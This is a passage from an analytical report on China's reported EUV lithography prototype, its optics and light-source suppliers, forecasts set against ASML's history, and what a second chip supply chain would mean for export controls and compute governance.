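This is all consistent with ASML's statement that it has sold no EUV system to a Chinese customer, which covers only complete machines sold by ASML itself. But it shows that controls on a product are less effective once the product has been taken apart. Potkin found older ASML equipment, not necessarily EUV, on a Chinese auction site as recently as October 2025. A DUV machine might supply motors, sensors and electronics, but its optics are useless at 13.5 nm, so the builders would have to get EUV mirrors elsewhere or make them.

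One of the two people said CIOMP had achieved a breakthrough in "integrating" EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which allowed the machine to start working in early 2025. The optics still needed significant refinement. Both people said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because researchers had struggled to get optical systems like those from Zeiss.

"Integrating" could mean that CIOMP made the whole projection objective, or only that it got light from the source through the illumination mirrors. The account gives no numerical aperture, wavefront error, source power or resolution. It also does not report a pattern printed in resist, which CIOMP had achieved by 2017 with a much simpler two-mirror device. A machine that has not produced working chips could be anything from a light source with some mirrors attached to a scanner that prints good patterns, but too slowly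 or unreliably.

In March 2025, two months after the US listing, CIOMP advertised on its website for lithography researchers with doctorates. It offered "uncapped" salaries, research grants of up to 4 million yuan (about $560,000) and personal subsidies of 1 million yuan (about $140,000), Potkin reports. The advertisement doesn't connect CIOMP to the Shenzhen machine, but it is firmer evidence that the institute was expanding its lithography work, and it suggests that CIOMP needed more optical specialists.

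The reliability of the rest depends on the unnamed sources. They agree on the main facts, and Potkin supports parts of the background with policy documents, patents and auction listings. Some of the details are unflattering, which would be surprising if the sources wanted to advertise the project. But no photograph, measurement or official statement confirms their account of the machine, and CIOMP, Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. One source said that Huawei's teams are kept isolated and don't know what the others are working on. If the Shenzhen laboratory works the same way, a source who knows a lot about its recruitment may know little about its mirrors.

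Later news stories add no independent confirmation because they mostly repeat Reuters. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) is presented as a summary. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* opens by saying that the device "can produce advanced semiconductors", but then repeats Reuters' statement that it has not produced a working chip.

### The Dongguan reports and the Global Times

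In March 2025, before the Reuters report, some Chinese media reported that Huawei was testing a Chinese EUV machine at a factory in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen, according to the Hong Kong news site Asia Times. They said the Harbin Institute of Technology was responsible for the light source, CIOMP for the optics and SMEE for assembly, and that Huawei and SiCarrier were coordinating more than 3,000 researchers.

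The two accounts match on the province, the date, Huawei's leading role and the thousands of people at work. They could describe the same machine, with the wrong city in one account, or two different machines. They differ on who assembled the machine, since Potkin credits former ASML engineers and doesn't mention SMEE.

In both accounts, CIOMP is responsible for the optics, but this is weaker corroboration than it seems, because CIOMP had led the national EUV project and announced its results in 2017. Anyone guessing who was making the mirrors would have named it. Harbin would have been a similarly easy guess because of its long record with EUV light sources. Asia Times retells the March reports without naming the outlets or their sources, so those reports show little more than that the story was circulating before Reuters published.

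The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, replied to Reuters two days after the report appeared. According to Asia Times, its commentary argued that Reuters had relied on unnamed sources and that the report reflected Western unease, and it pointed to China's officially announced progress with DUV machines. Asia Times notes that the newspaper did not deny that a secret EUV laboratory existed. This is very weak evidence for the laboratory, because a party newspaper would have good reason not to confirm or deny a secret state project, whether or not it existed.

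### Who is said to do what

The table puts the claims about each organisation next to their basis.

| Organisation | Reported part in EUV work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Coordinates companies and institutes | Three unnamed people (Potkin); Chinese media (Asia Times) |
| Former ASML engineers | Built the Shenzhen prototype | Two unnamed people (Potkin) |
| CIOMP | Optics; getting EUV light into the optical system | Chinese media (Asia Times); one unnamed person (Potkin) |
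| SIOM | Research on light sources | Patents and a published paper |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Light source | Chinese media (Asia Times) |
| SMEE | Assembly of the whole machine | Chinese media (Asia Times) |
| SiCarrier | Coordinates researchers with Huawei | Chinese media (Asia Times) |

SIOM's work is the best documented publicly, though no public evidence places the institute in Shenzhen. Lin Nan, who had worked on EUV light at ASML's research division, joined SIOM in 2021. Potkin reports that Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. In March 2025 the team published an experiment that converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Asia Times gives the commercial standard as 5.5%, so SIOM's source would need about 1.6 times the laser power of a commercial one to produce the same amount of light. Lin moved to Beihang University in October 2025,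 and Asia Times found no public sign that he had gone to Shenzhen or had a formal connection with Huawei's programme.

SIOM's experiment used a solid-state laser, whereas ASML's machines use a carbon dioxide laser. Harbin's source also uses a solid-state laser to vaporise the tin, then a high-voltage discharge to turn the vapour into plasma. Chinese media put its output at about 100 watts, against nearly 600 for ASML's. With the same mirrors and resist, an exposure would take about six times as long. Some analysts told Asia Times that this type of source is hard to scale up and is normally used to inspect masks and test resists. If the Shenzhen machine is a close copy of ASML's, neither source is an obvious match, and Potkin does not say who built the one in the machine.

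SMEE's supposed role as the integrator is hard to reconcile with its products, which are far less advanced than an EUV scanner. Its best mass-produced machine serves the 90 nm generation of chips, and it was still developing an immersion DUV machine for the 28 nm generation, according to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. SMEE is also no longer the only Chinese company trying to build advanced lithography machines. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2025 China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, which has ties to SiCarrier.

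SiCarrier's documented work is also in DUV. In late 2023 it received a patent for making 5 nm-class chips without EUV, according to TrendForce, citing Bloomberg. The method uses coatings on the sides of printed lines to turn each line into four finer ones. Huawei and its partners were therefore working on a way around EUV while reportedly trying to build an EUV machine.

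## China's EUV position in 2026, the forecasts and compute governance

The Shenzhen prototype stayed secret in 2026. Potkin (2026) mentions it in one sentence of a July Reuters report and says it is years from production. No measurement of its light, mirrors or images appears to have become public. The EUV hardware that China exhibited that year was a light source from a start-up. China also reportedly began series production of advanced lithography machines, which use DUV.

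### Langdao's light source

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company that grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, exhibited a prototype EUV source in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Like ASML's source, it fires a laser at droplets of tin. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the company's product page lists a 1,000 W laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running. Staff at the exhibition, referring to the source rather than a whole lithography machine, told the newspaper Jiefang Daily that about 90% of the system was Chinese-made and that volume production was three to five years away.

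ASML's sources reached 250 W in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour. They now produce about 600 W, enough for 220 wafers an hour, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). ASML has also shown a 1,000 W version that it expects to raise output to about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. Langdao's 15 W is about a seventeenth of the 2018 figure and a fortieth of today's.

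The true gap may be wider, because Langdao does not state where it measured the light. ASML measures its own after the collector mirror. If Langdao measured at the plasma, less than 15 W would reach the rest of a machine, because a collector misses some of the light and absorbs part of what it catches.

Getting 15 W from a 1,000 W laser is an efficiency of 1.5%. At that efficiency, a 250 W source would need a laser of about 17 kW. A stronger laser also sends more tin onto the collector and shortens the collector's life, so Langdao can't simply use a bigger one. The Japanese company Gigaphoton reached 15 W with a prototype of the same type in the early 2010s, and its EUV sources are still used mainly in inspection tools.

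### How power and mirrors set the pace

Exposure time depends on how much light reaches the wafer, so less reflective mirrors compound the effect of a weak source. After the 11 reflections between collector and wafer, a 250 W source with 70% reflective mirrors delivers about 4.9 W. A 15 W source with 65% reflective mirrors delivers about 0.13 W, which is 38 times less. The mirrors account for a factor of 2.3 of that difference.

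Throughput rises more slowly than source power. ASML's sources became 2.4 times as powerful between 2018 and 2026, but its machines expose only about 1.8 times as many wafers an hour. One reason is that loading and aligning a wafer takes the same time whatever the source power. This handling time hardly matters with a weak source, because exposure takes up almost all the time. With a 15 W source, ASML's 2018 machine would expose roughly 8 to 11 wafers an hour, depending on how much of its time went into handling. If its mirrors reflected only 65% of the light, it would expose 3 to 5.

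### CIOMP's mirrors in 2026

There is little public news about the mirrors. *厚度决定速度* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, lists collector mirrors and multilayer coatings from CIOMP and its affiliates among the Chinese parts available to Langdao. It gives no reflectivity or lifetime figures and doesn't establish that Langdao bought any of these parts. A collector mirror is also less demanding than the mirrors in a projection objective, because it only has to gather light, not form the image of the chip pattern.

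In *EUV 현주소, 노광 굴기 마지막 퍼즐 '빛'*, an article for the Korean news agency Newspim, Bae (2026) finds no objective evidence that China has commercialised EUV mirrors. Bae credits CIOMP and SIOM with the basic research and names Guowang Optics and the CIOMP spin-off Guoke Jingmi as the main companies. Guowang is developing a projection lens for 28 nm-generation DUV machines and also does EUV research under Major Project 02.

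The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, claims that CIOMP's mirrors for the Shenzhen machine have a reflectivity of about 65%. Reuters did not report this figure, and the think tank relies heavily on news aggregators. CIOMP's coatings had already reached 65% by 2013, so the figure would not show progress even if it were correct.

### Chinese DUV machines and German lenses

On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. Potkin identified it the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It reportedly plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. These numbers are small for "mass production", since ASML installs roughly 130 immersion machines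 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The first Chinese machines are going to chipmakers for testing. Delays in imported Japanese parts have reportedly limited the number of machines.

In September, the Financial Times reported a higher target of 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of the year. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes that the reports describe the production effort differently. The two targets may cover the same machines, because Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address. Both targets come from unnamed sources.

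The newspaper's sources said that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, a more telling finding for CIOMP's field. Zeiss replied that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Both statements can be true, since the sources said such lenses might be available second-hand in China.

If the finding is right, Chinese lenses were probably not good enough for the country's leading DUV machine in 2026, or too few were available. China had begun work on a DUV machine with the highest NA nine years earlier. Huawei's investment arm has put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a young maker of ultra-precise optics, which also suggests that the existing suppliers had not solved the problem.

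This is indirect evidence about EUV, because EUV mirrors need molybdenum-silicon coatings and DUV lenses need lens glass. But makers of both have to polish and measure aspheres to very fine tolerances, and EUV tolerances are much tighter. EUV optics are also harder to find second-hand, because ASML has sold no EUV machine to a customer in China. Chinese optics firms are unlikely to be able to supply EUV objectives in quantity if a Chinese DUV machine still needs German lenses.

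In September 2026, the American technology site BGR described Aishengna as the only manufacturer capable of making EUV machines in the page summary of Griessel (2026), *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing*. This seems to be a mistake, because the corresponding sentence in the article follows one about ASML and plainly refers to ASML.

### The forecasts

Forecasts of Chinese EUV seem to conflict mainly because they refer to different milestones. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the government aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but that people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years", as quoted by Reuters that December. In the newest and most pessimistic estimate, experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine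 within the next decade, according to Jo (2026) in the Korea Herald article *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

| Date | Who | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | ASML's chief executive | China develops EUV technology | "many, many years" |
| December 2025 | Chinese government, according to unnamed people | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| December 2025 | People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
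| After December 2025 | Al Habtoor Research Centre | Volume production of 3 nm chips | 2028 to 2030 |
| October 2026 | Langdao's exhibition staff | Volume production of the light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Experts cited by Jo | A viable EUV machine | Doubtful before 2036 |

The estimate from people close to the project is more credible than the official goal, because they know the most about the machine and their date is later. Fouquet knows better than almost anyone how hard EUV is, but he has shareholders to reassure. The Korean professors whom Jo interviewed have no inside knowledge of the project, and one of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, did not know where Langdao had measured its output. Ahn thinks that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University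 adds that state-backed projects need to show results and attract funding, which is a reason to discount the estimate from Langdao's staff.

The Al Habtoor forecast is the weakest because it treats the original sources' dates for a first working chip as dates for volume production at 3 nm. An earlier optimistic forecast has not held up well. In March 2025, Chinese media expected trial production of a Huawei EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026, but Tom's Hardware found no primary source confirming this.

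### The comparison with ASML

ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines appeared in 2019. If China took the same 18 years from early 2025, its first commercial chips made with Chinese EUV machines would appear in 2043.

But the starting points may not match. ASML installed pre-production machines at customers' sites in 2011, eight years before the commercial chips. If the Shenzhen prototype were as advanced as those machines, the same pace would lead to commercial chips in 2033. Nothing public shows that it is. The 2011 machines printed fine patterns, and nobody has reported a pattern from Shenzhen. Van Gerven (2025), in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, considers even calling it a "prototype" generous.

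China has some advantages that could help it develop EUV faster than ASML did. Its engineers already know that EUV works in a factory and which kind of light source won, neither of which ASML knew for certain during development. They also have former ASML staff, old parts to take apart and a large published literature. Money is less of an obstacle too. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, while China's latest national chip fund holds $47.5 billion, though for many purposes besides EUV.

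ASML could rely on Zeiss for mirrors and TRUMPF for lasers, and it bought the light-source maker Cymer. China has to replace all three at once. Knowing the right design also doesn't remove the slow work of raising the source's power and keeping the machine running. Even with those suppliers, ASML needed about five years to raise its source's power from about 55 W in 2013 to 250 W.

Commercial production therefore seems more likely to start in the 2030s than in 2028 or 2043, but the comparison rests on a single company and can't narrow the range much.

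### A first chip and a supply of chips

The 2028 and 2030 dates refer to working chips. A team could meet that goal with a handful of chips from a machine that breaks down every few days. Volume production needs a machine that runs for months, aligns each layer accurately with the one before and leaves few defects. Production at a competitive cost also needs speed. A machine that exposes 10 wafers an hour has 1/22 the output of ASML's current model and takes up at least as much factory space.

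Cost may matter less for AI chips, however, than for phone chips. Suppose one machine exposes 8 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, making about 56,000 exposures a year. If each wafer needs ten EUV layers and carries 60 large AI chips, half of which work, the machine yields about 170,000 working chips a year. Western companies install millions, but 170,000 is enough for a very large computing centre. If the state is willing to pay, the main obstacles to a small Chinese supply are therefore the 80% running time and 50% yield rather than speed, and Chinese EUV is not close to demonstrating either.

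Without EUV, China makes advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV. This works better for phone chips than for larger data-centre chips, which are more likely to be ruined by random defects: if 80% of chips with an area of 1 cm² work, only about 17% with an area of 8 cm² do (0.8 to the eighth power). Designers can make more of the large chips usable by switching off their faulty parts. Even so, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?*, TechInsights expects low yields to make SMIC's newest DUV-only process, N+3, unviable for data-centre AI chips. According to *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026), the chief executive of Zeiss also thinks that China can't compete in the long run without EUV, though Zeiss has a financial interest in that view. SMIC does make AI chips for Huawei on an older DUV process, so the lack of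 EUV limits China's supply of AI chips but doesn't end it.

### What a single supplier lets governments do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out three properties of computing power that governments rely on when they want to steer AI through its hardware. Outsiders can detect large training runs, because these need buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can withhold chips from a buyer. Inspectors can, in principle, measure how much computation someone has used. The existence of only one EUV supplier strengthens the second property most, since one Dutch licence decision has kept the machines out of every Chinese chip factory.

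It could also help governments build safeguards into chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so the countries where they work could require a meter or a licence check in every chip. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny security blocks on the chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. The chip stops unless its owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Nobody has built a working prototype.

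ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines and knows where it has delivered them. Inspectors enforcing a treaty could therefore multiply the number of machines by their throughput to get an upper limit on how many EUV-made chips exist, and compare it with what each country declares.

A second supply chain would weaken all three uses, though not equally:

- **Export limits** would lose force as soon as Chinese factories could make enough good chips at home. If China exported the chips or the machines, the limits would weaken for third countries as well.
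- **Built-in safeguards** would cover only Western chips unless China agreed to adopt them. Buyers who disliked them would have somewhere else to go.
- **Chip counts** would depend on China declaring its own machines. By the estimate above, a single slow machine in a secret laboratory could add 170,000 undeclared chips a year if it ran reliably.

The count is already incomplete, because DUV machines make AI chips too and there are far more of them.

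Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip safeguards need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread widely. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the safeguards would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Both dates for a first Chinese EUV chip fall before then, but Jo's experts doubt that China will have a viable machine even by a later date. If they are right and governments start soon, there may be time to establish the safeguards before China has a large chip supply of its own.

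Some methods of compute governance do not depend on who makes the chips. A large data centre draws a lot of power and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Cloud companies can check who their customers are. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from the behaviour of a computing cluster, but only when the operator was not trying to hide it. Inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, so they would still need access to the sites. A Chinese supply chain would probably also have few key suppliers, which would let Beijing control it much as Western governments control theirs. The two sides could reach an agreement, but neither could impose it on the other by refusing to sell.

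### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it

The case that the controls slowed China rests on how far its chipmaking still lags. MERICS, a German research institute on China, judged from SMIC's first 7 nm phone chip that the company was roughly five years behind its Taiwanese rival TSMC, which has EUV. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) says the campaign against China's chip industry has "somewhat curbed" the country's progress in AI. The bank UBS puts Chinese lithography at about ASML's 2004 level, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative*.

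In the same article, Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, makes the opposing case that the restrictions force chipmakers to work with Chinese suppliers, who then improve their machines as chipmakers use them. Before the restrictions, a factory had little reason to risk its output on an untested machine. Tom's Hardware, citing industry figures, reports that domestic equipment rose from about 10% of Chinese factories' purchases to 35% in 2025, within three years. In lithography the domestic share was only 18%, and most of that was for older chips and packaging.

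The controls cut off China's access to EUV machines at once, while the domestic suppliers they encouraged need years to replace them. China's EUV effort began before the controls, since CIOMP was leading a national project by 2008 and its follow-up began in 2017, before Washington started to press the Dutch. The controls added urgency, money and willing customers. So far the delay looks larger than the gain, because without the controls China could have bought EUV machines years ago. That would change if Chinese machines became good enough to make the controls irrelevant, which as of 2026 looks closer for DUV than for EUV.

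The MATCH Act, a US bill introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026 and still pending that summer, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers. It would also ban servicing the machines they already own, and would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. The Dutch licence rules described above allow case-by-case approval, so the Netherlands would have to tighten them considerably to match the Act. A servicing ban would affect the ASML machines that make nearly all of China's advanced chips. Chinese factories are already preparing for one with outside engineers and second-hand parts, and it would give them their strongest reason yet to buy from Aishengna.
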